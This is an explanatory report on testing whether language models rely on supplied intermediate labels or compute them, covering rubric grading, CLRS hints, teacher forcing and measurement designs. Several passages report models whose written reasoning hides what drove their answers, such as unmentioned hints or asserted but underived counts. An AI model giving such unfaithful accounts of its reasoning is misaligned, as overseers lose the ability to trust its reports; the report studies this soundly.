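# How to tell whether a model uses supplied intermediate labels or computes them itself

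## The question and the terms it needs

Many language model tasks have a middle step. Someone marking an exam fills in a rubric before adding up the score, and someone predicting what a short program prints tracks the value of each variable from line to line. Some benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for measuring AI systems) and some training sets give the model the correct result of that step along with the question. A high score is then hard to interpret, because the model may have done the whole task, or it may have copied the supplied result and done only the easy part.

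This matters when the middle result is missing or wrong. A school that buys an automatic grader because of its benchmark score has no filled-in rubrics to give it. If it did, it could calculate the grades in a spreadsheet. And a teacher who corrects an entry in a rubric expects the grade to change accordingly, which happens only if the model works from the rubric. According to Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the Chain*, that expectation is a large part of why developers make models fill in checklists and rubrics, which they want to be able to inspect, edit and override.

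### A rubric with four entries

Take a chemistry exam. The question and a student's written answer to it are the input, X. A rubric lists four things that a good answer contains, worth 3, 2, 2 and 1 points, and the grader marks each one true or false. The four marks together are the intermediate label, Z: a result that stands between the input and the final answer. Suppose the correct marks for this student are (true, false, true, false). The final answer, Y, is the score, and the answer rule, C, turns marks into a score by adding up points:

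Y = C(Z) = 3z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ + 1z₄

Each z is 1 for true and 0 for false, so this student gets 3 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 5. The rule is deterministic, meaning the same marks always give the same score. A grader needs chemistry only to get from X to Z, and can skip that step when given Z.

Real datasets have this structure. Sonkar, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset*, collected 1,264 student responses to four questions from a college chemistry course. Teaching assistants marked them against 27 rubric items, each with its own point value, and a response's score is the total for the items it satisfies. Somov and colleagues use this dataset alongside three other tasks in which a rule determines the answer. In those tasks, Z is a set of yes/no questions about a factual claim, a query over a table, or a line-by-line record of a program's variables.

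Z can be a supplied label, which comes from the benchmark, the training data or a tool, or an own label, which the model writes out before answering. The model usually writes its own labels as part of its chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes chain of thought as a technique that can improve accuracy and also "indicate how it arrived at its answer". Much of the difficulty comes from the separate question of whether it does indicate this.

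An internal label is a pattern in a model's activations that stands for a mark, such as "the third item is true", that nobody gave the model and the model never wrote. A neural network consists of layers of connected nodes, and its activations are the numbers those nodes output as it processes a particular input. The activations change from one exam answer to the next, while the network's parameters stay the same. Finding an internal label takes special tools, such as a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from activations.

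### Four ways to a score of 5

A model that returns 5 for this student may have read the four rubric marks in its prompt and added 3 and 2. It could do this without any chemistry, and it would do just as well if the student's answer were deleted.

Alternatively, the model may have read the student's text, assigned the four marks itself and added them up. Most people picture this when they hear that a model "graded the exam".

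A model might also work out the same four marks without writing them down, so that they exist only in its activations and the reader sees just the 5.

There may also have been no marks anywhere. Perhaps long answers full of the right vocabulary tend to score well in the training data, and the model learned that pattern. It could then output 5 without determining whether the student earned the third item. It could also have seen this answer and its grade in training.

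A direct route is any way of getting from X to Y that does not pass through the label shown in the text. The silent calculation is therefore also a direct route, even though it does everything a conscientious grader would do. So evidence that a model ignores the written rubric is not enough to show that it grades by vocabulary, because it may be using a good rubric of its own that does not appear in the text.

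All these routes end in 5, so a benchmark that records only the final score counts each as a success. More data alone does not help, because the routes agree whenever the label is correct, and on this benchmark it always is. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 scores right with correct rubrics in its prompt. It could be a pure reader that makes ten addition errors, or a competent grader that ignores the supplied marks and misjudges the chemistry ten times. A result of 9,000 right out of 10,000 would also fit both explanations.

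Even if every model used a rubric, its score would not always show how it had filled the rubric in. Three different fillings give a score of 5: (true, false, true, false), (true, true, false, false) and (false, true, true, true). Only four of the sixteen possible fillings, those that score 0, 1, 7 or 8, can be worked out from the score. A model that credits this student with the second item instead of the third gets the right total even though two of its marks are wrong.

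Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which couples neural networks to fixed logical rules, call this problem a reasoning shortcut. (In their papers, "label" usually means the final answer, and what this report calls Z is a "concept".) *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that systematically mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops in all the right places, so measuring its stopping accuracy does not distinguish it from a network that sees correctly. The mistake shows if the rule changes so that the car may proceed in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the street. The same network may then drive towards a person it has classified as a red light.

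Training that rewards only the final answer does not resolve this. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) works through a task in which a network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. A sum of 10 fits nine ordered pairs, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), and gives no information about which pair is correct. A network that gets the digits wrong but the sums right already has the best possible training score, so ordinary training does not correct it. The paper's method resolves the ambiguity with one labelled image of each digit, which provides a little direct information about Z.

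Many of these neuro-symbolic systems at least compute the answer from the concepts by design. A language model isn't built to do this, so it can write a rubric and then base its score on something else. The rubric itself may also be poor. *FACT-E* (2026), a proposal for evaluating chains of thought, points out that a correct answer often follows flawed or invented reasoning steps.

### Three questions that people run together

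Can the model compute Z? Does it use a Z that it is given? Does its written reasoning report what it used? These questions can have different answers for a language model. For a good human grader the answer to all three is yes, which is probably why discussions of model scores shift from one question to another.

A model can make good use of a label that it does not reliably produce. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks that require applying a scheme across several images. When the researchers supplied verified information about the individual instances, in order, exact accuracy rose by an average of 54.6 percentage points. The gain was 36.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 75.0 for GPT-4.1-mini. Models that were weaker unaided generally gained more. The assisted scores alone would therefore greatly overstate how well these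 models perform unaided.

A model may depend on a supplied label even when it can do the work itself. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually to suit it to a task. Every training answer was correct, and in every question the note "(Reward: 5)" stood beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others.

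Jia and Wu then removed the notes, and the models still answered 72 to 78% of questions correctly on average, so they could do the task. This is label-free accuracy, the share of items answered correctly when no label is supplied. When Jia and Wu instead moved "(Reward: 5)" to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100% of the time. This is the label-following rate, the share of items on which the model gives the answer that a deliberately wrong label implies. Models fine-tuned on the same task without notes followed the misplaced note on only 12 to 16% of items.

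So the same models could compute the answer and still relied on the supplied label. Correct training answers could not have prevented this, because solving the question and following the note gave the same answer on every training item. Unlike the rubric, the note marks the answer itself, so the model has nothing to add up, and the exact percentages may not hold for labels that take some work to convert. But the same logic applies to the rubric, since a grader might score three-quarters of exams correctly on its own and still copy almost any rubric it is given.

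A model that depends on labels may also have lost some of its ability to solve problems without them. On mathematics word problems that Jia and Wu recast as multiple choice, models trained with a perfectly reliable marker got only 32 to 41% right without it, compared with 81 to 87% for models whose marker had pointed to the correct option half the time. The two experiments used different training recipes, and Jia and Wu do not explain what caused the drop. Still, a high label-following rate alone does not show whether the model could solve the problem without the label.

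The remaining question concerns faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The model might read the supplied rubric, add up the points and then write, "The student explains core charge correctly, which earns 3 points." That may be true of the student, but it is a false account of where the 3 came from, since the model took it from the prompt. Something like this happens without any fine-tuning. Jia and Wu recount experiments from 2023 in which Turpin and colleagues inserted hints about the answer into prompts. The hints swayed the models, but the models' stated reasoning didn't mention them.

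Faithfulness in this sense is different from quality. The steps in a chain can all be correct and still be unfaithful because the answer came from elsewhere. An addition error doesn't make a chain unfaithful if that error is what led to the wrong score. *FACT-E* uses "intra-chain faithfulness" for something closer to soundness, meaning whether the steps are correct and depend on one another as they should.

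Writing a label also doesn't prove that the model worked it out. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about systems whose state changes step by step, includes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Accuracy fell towards the benchmark's baseline. The model still wrote long derivations, some as long as those it wrote with the mode on, but on inspection many asserted intermediate counts without properly deriving them. If a model filled in a grading rubric this way, the rubric would look the same as one based on a careful reading of the student's answer.

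### The causal diagram

A small diagram keeps these possibilities apart. Z here is the label in the text, whoever put it there.

```
X ───► Z ───► Y
│             ▲
└─────────────┘
```

The arrow from X to Z represents the step that requires chemistry, which is reading the student's answer and deciding on the marks. When the benchmark supplies Z, human annotators have done this step rather than the model. The arrow from Z to Y represents using the marks, ideally through C. The long arrow from X to Y covers every direct route, whether the model works out marks without stating them or responds to the answer's vocabulary. Somov and colleagues set up the problem in much the same way, but write M (for "mediator") instead of Z. Their model first produces the label from X, then predicts Y from X and the label.

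Agreement between a rubric and a score is weak evidence that the score depends on the rubric. In the diagram, a strong exam answer leads to more rubric items marked true (Z), and it also raises the score (Y) directly. Z and Y will therefore rise and fall together even if Z has no effect on Y.

To find out whether Z affects the model's answer, an experimenter has to set Z by hand and leave X alone. Changing one variable while holding the rest fixed is called a causal intervention. Let h(X) be the correct marks. A model that follows the rubric answers C(Z), and a model that ignores it answers g(X), some function of the exam text alone. When Z = h(X) and the second model is accurate, C(Z) and g(X) are the same number. If the experimenter replaces the marks with an edited set, z*, the first model's answer becomes C(z*), while the second's is still g(X).

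If we change the third mark in the rubric from true to false, the marks imply a score of 3, but the student's text still deserves 5. Swapping the second and third marks would also make the rubric wrong, but the implied score would stay at 5, so we could not tell the two models apart.

If each route runs without slips, the scores come out as follows.

| How the model gets its score | Correct marks in the text | Third mark changed to false | No marks supplied |
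|---|---|---|---|
| Reads supplied marks | 5 | 3 | No basis for a score |
| Writes its own marks and adds them up | 5 | 3, if the edit is to the marks it wrote | 5 |
| Works out marks only in its activations | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses no marks | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The column with correct marks is the only one that resembles an ordinary benchmark run, and the only one in which every row is the same. The bottom two rows match in every column, so distinguishing them requires looking at the activations, because no edit to the rubric can do it. Real models are also less consistent than the table. They can use different routes on different exams, and Somov and colleagues found that models whose scores agreed with their own rubrics often failed to update the score after an edit.

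## Finding every place where the labels enter

Deleting a rubric from the prompt may not remove every source of its labels. The same labels could appear in a worked example or a tool's output, and the model may have trained on thousands of filled-in rubrics. Any test that removes or alters labels therefore starts with a list of the places where they enter, in training and in testing.

You can find where labels enter by listing everything the model receives before it answers one test item: the instructions, any examples, the item itself, and anything a tool returns. A second list, for one training item, also includes whatever the training process compares the model's output with. Any intermediate result on either list that the model did not produce itself is a supplied label. Checking what the code actually passes to the model is safer than relying on a paper's description, because "we use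 rubrics" can describe several quite different arrangements.

### Inputs, targets, examples and tools

In the simplest case, the label is in the test input, so the grader can answer without working through the chemistry. Labels that appear only in the training inputs can also cause problems, since Jia and Wu's models came to rely on notes that would not be available in real use.

A label can also be a training target. The model receives only the student's text, and training adjusts its parameters to bring its predicted marks closer to the annotators' marks. The model can't copy the annotators' marks because they aren't in its input. To do well on new exams, it has to compute them from the text, or at least something that usually agrees with them. So a label used only as a training target can teach the model to do the middle step, while the same label in the test input can replace that step.

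Training on targets does not guarantee that the model bases its score on the marks it predicts. It may learn marks and scores as two separate skills. (Concept bottleneck models, which calculate the answer only from the concepts they predict, are an attempt to prevent this.)

A worked example in the prompt contains another student's marks. It shows the format, the point values and perhaps how strict the graders were, but the model still has to mark the test exam itself, unless the two exams are so similar that copying the example's marks works.

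Whether a tool has supplied Z depends on what it did. A calculator that adds up marks the model chose has only applied the answer rule, but a search tool that finds this student's exam in the annotators' records has supplied Z, even if the benchmark's own files contain no rubrics.

### What CLRS calls a hint

The best-documented case is *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022), which predates most work on reasoning in language models. It takes 30 algorithms from a standard computer science textbook (CLRS are its authors' initials) and generates examples of each one running. Every example has an input, an output and a series of "hints", which are the algorithm's true intermediate states. In a shortest-path task, for instance, the output is the set of connections on the path, and the hints include the lengths calculated along the way.

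The term "hint" is misleading because it suggests help given during a test, whereas in the standard setup the network sees no true hints at test time.

A later version for language models makes the roles easy to see. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) includes this example of insertion sort, which takes the elements of a list from left to right and moves each one back to its place among those already sorted:

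| Role | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | 5 2 4 3 1 |
| Intermediate states, which the model must write | 2 5 4 3 1, then 2 4 5 3 1, then 2 3 4 5 1 |
| Output, the only part that counts towards the score | 1 2 3 4 5 |

The intermediate lists are targets during training, and the model writes its own at test time. Only the final list is scored, so a model could write three wrong lists followed by the right one and get full marks.

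The labels enter differently for different models even within this benchmark. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model, on the intermediate states and then tested it without examples. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, without that training but with two examples in its prompt. Gemma did better, but the two tests differed in model, training and prompt. McLeish, Schwarzschild and Goldstein (2024), in *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning*, turned the original tasks into word problems and left out the hints. "Accuracy on CLRS" can refer to any of these setups.

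The CLRS-Text researchers also switched off tools, including code interpreters. Programs for these textbook algorithms are common on GitHub, so a model with an interpreter could write a sorting program from memory, run it, and get back the sorted list without doing the sorting itself.

How much each label contains also matters. Depth-first search explores a graph by following one path as far as it goes and then backing up. The CLRS hints for this algorithm record, for every node, which node the search came from. Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023), in *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, point out that these records are enough to determine the next step, so a network that carries them forward doesn't have to store its path any other way. They replaced most of the records with information about the current node only, which forced the network to store and recall the rest. They also had to stop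 passing the network's hidden numbers from step to step, because the network could have rebuilt the missing records there.

### Feeding hints back, and teacher forcing

The original CLRS models are graph neural networks, which treat each element of a list as a node and let the nodes exchange numerical messages. One step of their operation goes like this:

1. An encoder converts the input and the current hint into numbers for each node.
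2. A processor, the same one at every step, passes messages between nodes and updates those numbers.
3. A decoder reads off a prediction of the next hint.
4. The predicted hint goes back to the encoder as the current hint for the next step.

After the last step, another decoder reads off the answer. During training, a number called the loss measures the errors in both the hints and the answer:

L = L_output + Σₜ L_hint(t)

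The sum runs over the steps t. So far the true hints are only targets, but training can also change step 4 to feed in the true hint instead of the predicted one. This is called teacher forcing, and it makes the same hint a target at one step and an input at the next.

Anyone who trains language models on written reasoning also supplies intermediate labels, usually without thinking of it that way. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains teacher forcing with machine translation, where a model learns to predict each word of a French sentence from the correct preceding words, regardless of what it would have written itself. Ordinary language model training works in a similar way. If a developer fine-tunes a grader on texts that contain an exam, the correct marks and the score, in that order, the model always sees the correct marks when it practises predicting the score. The developer may overlook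 this by thinking of the marks only as something the model learns to produce. The model never practises scoring from its own flawed marks, which is what it will have to do in use.

Researchers call the resulting weakness exposure bias, meaning that the model performs badly after its own errors. Even a low error rate adds up over a long computation. Suppose a network gets each step right 99% of the time under teacher forcing, where it receives the correct previous state. If it runs on its own outputs instead and never recovers from a mistake, it completes 15 steps correctly 86% of the time and 63 steps only 53% of the time.

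Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of teacher forcing on the CLRS benchmark in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*. The original models received true hints with probability 0.5 during training, because the loss otherwise tended to grow without limit. Ibarz and colleagues stabilised training by other means and removed this teacher forcing. They trained on inputs of up to 16 elements for most tasks and tested on inputs of 64. Restoring teacher forcing significantly reduced performance on the sorting algorithms and on Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes of a graph. It improved performance on naïve string matching, which looks for a short pattern in a longer string by trying every position, but they do not explain why.

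When they trained a single network on all 30 tasks, teacher forcing lowered average performance more than removing any of their other improvements did. Their explanation is that correct hints are not available at test time, so the network receives inputs unlike those it trained on. That seems right for sorting, but given the string matching result, an evaluator can't assume teacher forcing always hurts performance.

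### Did the hints help?

Researchers originally thought hints were nearly essential for getting networks to work on larger inputs than they had trained on. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues tested this by training three kinds of network with and without hints in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022). The scores are averages over all 30 algorithms, on test inputs that differ from the training inputs, mainly in size.

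| Network | With hints | Without hints | Algorithms on which no hints did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | 51.02 | 60.04 | 22 of 30 |
| PGN | 52.31 | 57.02 | 20 of 30 |
| GAT | 44.69 | 49.53 | 16 of 30 |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having hints as targets. The with-hints averages for MPNN and PGN are the same as those Ibarz and colleagues list for the original benchmark models, which received true hints half the time, so teacher forcing probably lowered these scores. PGN also uses the hints to decide which nodes exchange messages, so removing them changes the network's connections as well as its training targets.

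In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova made a fairer comparison, using the improved network of Ibarz and colleagues as their baseline. They kept the part of the network that would normally predict hints and feed them back, but trained the network only on final answers, so what that part fed back did not have to match the hints. This version beat the hint-trained baseline on 14 of 18 tasks. It scored 90.7% on sorting, and 98.7% after they also trained it to treat lists with the same relative order alike. However, Hint-ReLIC, a more elaborate way of using hints, beat the plain no-hint version on 14 of the 17 tasks for which the paper gives both scores. Hints can therefore still help, even though a network can do well without them.

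Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also identify the number of steps the network runs as a label that most inventories would miss. The usual "no hint" model takes this number from the algorithm it is supposed to learn. Its sorting scores ranged from 68.5% to 81.3% depending on which sorting algorithm set the number, even though every sorting algorithm gives the same output. In many graph algorithms, the number of steps is related to the graph's diameter (the greatest distance between any two nodes), so the step count alone can reveal something about the solution. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova replaced the algorithm's step count with a fixed multiple of the input size.

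These experiments are now three or four years old and mostly compare final scores. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (September 2026), Mylonas and Spyropoulos looked at what a hint-trained network does on the way to its answer. They trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort with lists of 16 numbers. The error on final answers fell quickly while the error on hints barely changed. They then applied the answer decoder, which is normally used only at the end, to the network's internal state after each step.

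That decoder produced a fully sorted list for 32 of 64 test lists after four steps and for 52 after ten. Real insertion sort finished none of the 64 before step 14. The network seems to have learned another way to sort, even though it had true intermediate states as targets throughout training.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos caution that the decoder was never meant for those early steps, and that an early sorted list does not show which procedure the network uses. Their loss curves also cover only 1,000 training steps, compared with the 10,000 that Ibarz and colleagues used, so longer training might have reduced the hint error. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova ran a similar check on lists of 64 and found that their hint-trained network kept some of the algorithm's sequential order. But they also saw a weak connection between the network's intermediate and final predictions, and suggested that a network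 may learn the hints as a separate task. At the least, training a model on the correct steps is poor evidence that it follows them.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos also built a network that does follow them. It gives each number in the list one of six roles, such as "the element now moving left", and rounds its internal state back to those roles after every step. They trained it with full teacher forcing on lists of 16 numbers and tested it on its own predictions. It sorted every test list correctly at lengths 16, 64 and 128. Teacher forcing probably did no harm here because rounding makes a correct prediction identical to the true state it replaces, so small inaccuracies cannot build up.

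The network's perfect score depended on two kinds of supplied information. First, ordinary code compares neighbouring numbers and gives the network the result during both training and testing, so the network learns how to use the result but not how to tell which number is larger. Second, training included an extra target indicating whether the current element had reached its place. Without that target, the network sorted 0% of lists, even at length 16, although it could in principle have worked out whether the element was in place from information it already had.

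### A problem where the labels are indispensable

Sorting can be solved in many ways, so a network can reach the right answer without following the hints. Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a problem with no easy alternative solution. Each input is a row of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, but the learner isn't told which k.

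Suppose the secret positions hold +1, −1, −1 and +1. The intermediate labels are the products of the first two values and the last two, both −1. Multiplying these labels gives the answer, +1. For larger k, the pairing repeats until one product remains.

Learning this from answers alone is hard because a guess with all but one position right agrees with the answer half the time, just as often as a guess with none right. With 64 numbers and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of positions. A label for the product of one pair narrows the search to 2,016 possible pairs, and only the correct pair matches the label every time.

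Kim and Suzuki prove three things about training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps that reduce the loss.

- Without intermediate labels, training needs a very large number of steps. If the training set grows exponentially with d, no polynomial number of steps is enough. For smaller training sets the proven bound is weaker.
- With intermediate labels as targets and teacher forcing, a simple one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can learn the problem in a single update.
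- With the labels as targets but without teacher forcing, log₂ k updates are enough, which is 5 for k = 32. This requires extra unlabelled inputs, which the method uses to detect when early steps aren't yet informative and to blank out the steps that depend on them.

They also trained small transformers on 100,000 examples with 64 numbers each. For k = 32, the model trained only on answers never did better than guessing. The model trained with intermediate targets, but without teacher forcing or the check on early steps, improved at the intermediate products, then became unstable, and its answers were no better than guesses. Adding either teacher forcing or the check solved the problem.

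Here teacher forcing produced a model that computes the labels, since it generates every intermediate product itself at test time. But the proof covers only a simplified transformer whose design suits multiplying pairs, and the hardness result assumes small errors in the gradients, which an adversary may choose. The hardness result also applies only to this way of training, since ordinary algebra solves the problem easily. I would not read this as a general defence of teacher forcing. It fits with the sorting results if what matters is whether the model can learn an easier way to get the answer during training, but none of these papers tests that directly.

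### An inventory to fill in

The table below has two columns filled in for an imaginary grading model. Its developer fine-tuned it on texts in which the correct marks come before the score, and tests it on new exams, giving it two worked examples and a calculator. Each cell should give the label's content and who produced it, because "yes" alone would not distinguish the annotators' marks from the model's own.

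This grader isn't given the correct marks for the exam it is grading, so its test score can't come from copying them. But it was only trained on scoring from correct marks, and an evaluator who looked only at the test setup would miss that.

| Where a label can enter | Example grader: training | Example grader: test | System under review: training | System under review: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
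| The item itself | None | None | | |
| Earlier text or state that the model continues from | Annotators' marks, just before the score | The model's own marks | | |
| Prediction targets | Annotators' marks and the score | None | | |
| Worked examples | None | Annotators' marks for two other students | | |
| Tool replies | None | Sum of points for the model's own marks | | |
| Settings taken from the correct solution, such as the number of steps | None | None | | |

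## Measuring how much of the gain the supplied labels account for

An inventory of where labels enter doesn't measure how much of a score depends on them. If a grader has the correct marks in its prompt, they might account for one point of its accuracy or forty. An evaluator can find out by having the model grade the same exams several times, changing only the information it is given about the marks.

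### Four conditions on the same exams

| Condition | What the model reads | What it writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | The student's answer | The score | A_none |
| Own label | The student's answer | Four marks, then the score | A_own |
| Correct supplied label | The student's answer and the correct marks | The score | A_gold |
| Supplied label without X | The correct marks | The score | A_label |

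Every prompt includes the four rubric items and their point values. If only the prompts with marks included them, the comparison would not separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the rubric.

The no-label condition requires preventing the model from writing its own labels. Many current models reason at length before they answer unless this is turned off, and they may fill in the rubric as they reason. A run in which the model does so belongs in the own-label row. Even when it writes no labels, the model may still compute marks in its activations, and no prompt can rule that out.

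The difference in accuracy between no label and own label is the effect of writing the marks down, and the difference between own label and correct supplied label is the effect of replacing the model's marks with correct ones. Testing the model with the label but without X shows whether it still needs the student's answer once it has the marks. The accuracy from giving every student the most common grade is a useful baseline, since some of the accuracy in every row could come from guessing.

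These comparisons assume that the prompts are otherwise alike. To match them, the evaluator can keep a line for the marks in the same place in every prompt and, when there are none, fill it with "not available" once for each of the four marks. For the own-label condition, the evaluator can have the model write its marks in one call, then paste them into that line in a second call. The model's marks and the annotators' marks then appear in the same format, so only their content differs.

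Differences in answer format can produce a false gain. *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (Yan, Sawada and Goyal, 2025) compares ordinary multiple-choice testing with a two-stage version. In the first stage, a model writes a free response to the question without seeing the options. In the second, a model sees only that response and the options, and picks an option. In the ordinary test, more than 40% of Gemma 2-9B's responses and more than 30% of Llama 3.1-8B's contained no answer that a widely used evaluation program could extract. The two-stage version had no such failures. Anyone who had compared the two directly would have credited the staging with points that came from easier answer extraction. Yan and colleagues therefore wrote better prompts for the ordinary test, which reduced the failure rate to below 10% for most models.

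Writing marks also gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of what the marks contain. To check whether extra computation explained their results, Yan and colleagues had models answer twice in the ordinary way, with the first response available on the second attempt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, this lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy by 2.5 points, while the staged version raised it by 11.1. A grading study could use a similar control by having the model copy part of the student's answer before scoring it.

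### Splitting a 39-point gain

Suppose the four conditions give these results on 100 exams. The numbers are invented.

- No label: 52%
- Own label: 58%
- Correct supplied label: 91%
- Supplied label without X: 90%

The gain from supplying labels splits into two parts:

A_gold − A_none = (A_gold − A_own) + (A_own − A_none)

91 − 52 = (91 − 58) + (58 − 52)

39 = 33 + 6

The model gains 6 of the 39 points with its own labels and the other 33 only when someone supplies the labels. A school without filled-in rubrics should expect 58% from this grader. The last condition makes the 91% look even worse, because the model grades only one fewer exam correctly when every student's answer is deleted.

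The equation holds for any numbers because A_own cancels out, so it isn't evidence by itself. It is useful because calculating the two parts requires measuring A_own, which a benchmark that always supplies labels never does. Either part can be negative, for example when a model does worse after writing out its own labels.

The split describes what changes when labels appear in the text. The model's unaided ability is already part of the starting point, so the 6 points don't measure everything it can do for itself. It may have graded some of the 52 exams it scored correctly without labels properly, without writing any marks.

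### Why the student's answer stops mattering

A result like the 90% for labels alone is expected whenever a fixed rule turns marks into a score, because the marks then fully determine the score.

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The uncertainty about Y that remains once someone knows Z is the conditional entropy:

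H(Y|Z) = −Σ_z p(z) Σ_y p(y|z) log₂ p(y|z)

With Y = C(Z), every set of marks leads to exactly one score. That score has probability 1 and every other score has probability 0. Since log₂ 1 = 0, and terms with zero probability count as zero, the whole sum is zero. Further information can't increase conditional entropy, and entropy is never negative, so adding X gives

0 ≤ H(Y|X,Z) ≤ H(Y|Z) = 0

The information that X adds about Y once Z is known is the difference between the two conditional entropies:

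I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z) = 0

When the prompt contains the correct marks (true, false, true, false), the score is 5 no matter what the student wrote about core charge. Accuracy with correct labels therefore tests only whether the model can read Z and apply C. Harder exams would not make it a test of chemistry, because harder chemistry changes only the step the annotators have already done.

The proof covers what a perfect reader could learn, but models make mistakes. A model that adds badly might do better when it also sees the student's answer, because it can fall back on a general impression of quality. Another might do worse because it replaces the supplied marks with its own. So A_gold and A_label can differ even when the rule is exact, and the difference then comes from how the model uses its input.

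The proof also assumes that the recorded scores follow the rule. Suppose graders sometimes deduct a point for poor presentation, which isn't in the rubric, so that half the students with this set of marks get 5 and half get 4. For those students, one bit of uncertainty about the score remains even when the marks are known, and the model can reduce it only by looking at the answer. Before using the argument, an evaluator should apply C to every set of correct marks and check that it gives the recorded score.

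No exact rule maps an explanation in ordinary English to an answer, but the explanation can still come close to determining the answer. GPQA, the dataset that contains GPQA-Diamond, includes explanations written by its expert annotators. Yan and colleagues gave six open-weight models these explanations and the answer options, but not the questions. On the 448 questions of GPQA-Main, the models chose correctly 95.5 to 99.3% of the time. When they used explanations they had written themselves, again without seeing the question while answering, they scored 28.3 to 45.3%.

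| Model | Ordinary test | Own explanation, question hidden | Expert explanation, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 23.7% | 28.3% | 95.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 43.1% | 41.5% | 99.3% |

The weaker model with an expert's explanation far outscores the stronger model without one. Llama's own knowledge of graduate-level science can account for almost none of that 95.8%.

These columns don't fit the four conditions exactly. In the ordinary test, the models saw the options from the start and could reason in writing, so it isn't a clean no-label run. Yan and colleagues also had a different purpose. They wanted to confirm that the second stage would reliably pick the right option when the explanation was right.

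### When the model's own marks are right

Own-label accuracy mixes exams on which the model's marks are all correct with exams on which at least one is wrong. If q is the share with fully correct marks, then

A_own = q × a_right + (1 − q) × a_wrong

where a_right and a_wrong are the accuracies on the two kinds of exam. Suppose the grader gets all four marks right on 50 of the 100 exams, scores 48 of those 50 correctly, and scores 10 of the other 50 correctly. Then A_own = 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 20% = 58%.

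Those last 10 may be exams where the model got the marks wrong but the total right, or exams that it scored directly. Models can also reach right answers through wrong steps outside grading. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) includes a solution in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, reaches the correct minimum value of 8 through invalid algebra.

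The 76-point difference between 96% and 20% doesn't measure the effect of correct marks alone, because correct marks weren't assigned to exams at random. The model gets its marks right when the student writes clearly and uses familiar terms, and those exams are easier to score by any method. Following the same two groups of exams through all four conditions shows this. These numbers are also invented, and they add up to the earlier totals.

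| Condition | Correct scores on the 50 exams with right own marks | Correct scores on the 50 exams with wrong own marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Own label | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| Correct supplied label | 48 | 43 | 91 |
| Supplied label without X | 47 | 43 | 90 |

Without any labels, the model scores 80% on the first group and 24% on the second. That gap accounts for 56 points of the 76-point difference.

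The table also shows where the two parts of the gain come from. Writing marks gains 8 exams in the first group and loses 2 in the second, for a net gain of 6. All 33 exams gained by supplying labels are in the second group, where the model's own marks were wrong. That pattern would point to marking as the weak step. If supplying correct marks had also raised the first group's total, the weak step would be something else, since those exams already had correct marks. Perhaps the model relies less on marks it wrote itself, or perhaps the two prompts differ in some unintended way.

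### How much of the difference is noise

On 100 exams, a 6-point difference is six exams, and a few unusual ones could produce that. The evaluator needs a confidence interval, a range of values for the true difference that are consistent with the data.

Since every exam goes through every condition, the calculation can use the change on each exam. Let d be 1 if the score is correct only with the model's own labels, −1 if it is correct only without them, and 0 if the result is the same both times. The standard error of the average change over n exams is

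SE = √(Var(d) / n)

and a 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose writing marks fixes 14 exams and spoils 8. The average change is 6 points, the standard error is 4.7, and the interval runs from −3 to 15. So the benefit of own labels in the invented example could easily be zero. A fair coin tossed once for each of the 22 exams that changed would give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 about 29% of the time.

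The 33-point difference is much safer. If supplying correct marks fixes 36 exams and spoils 3, the interval runs from 23 to 43.

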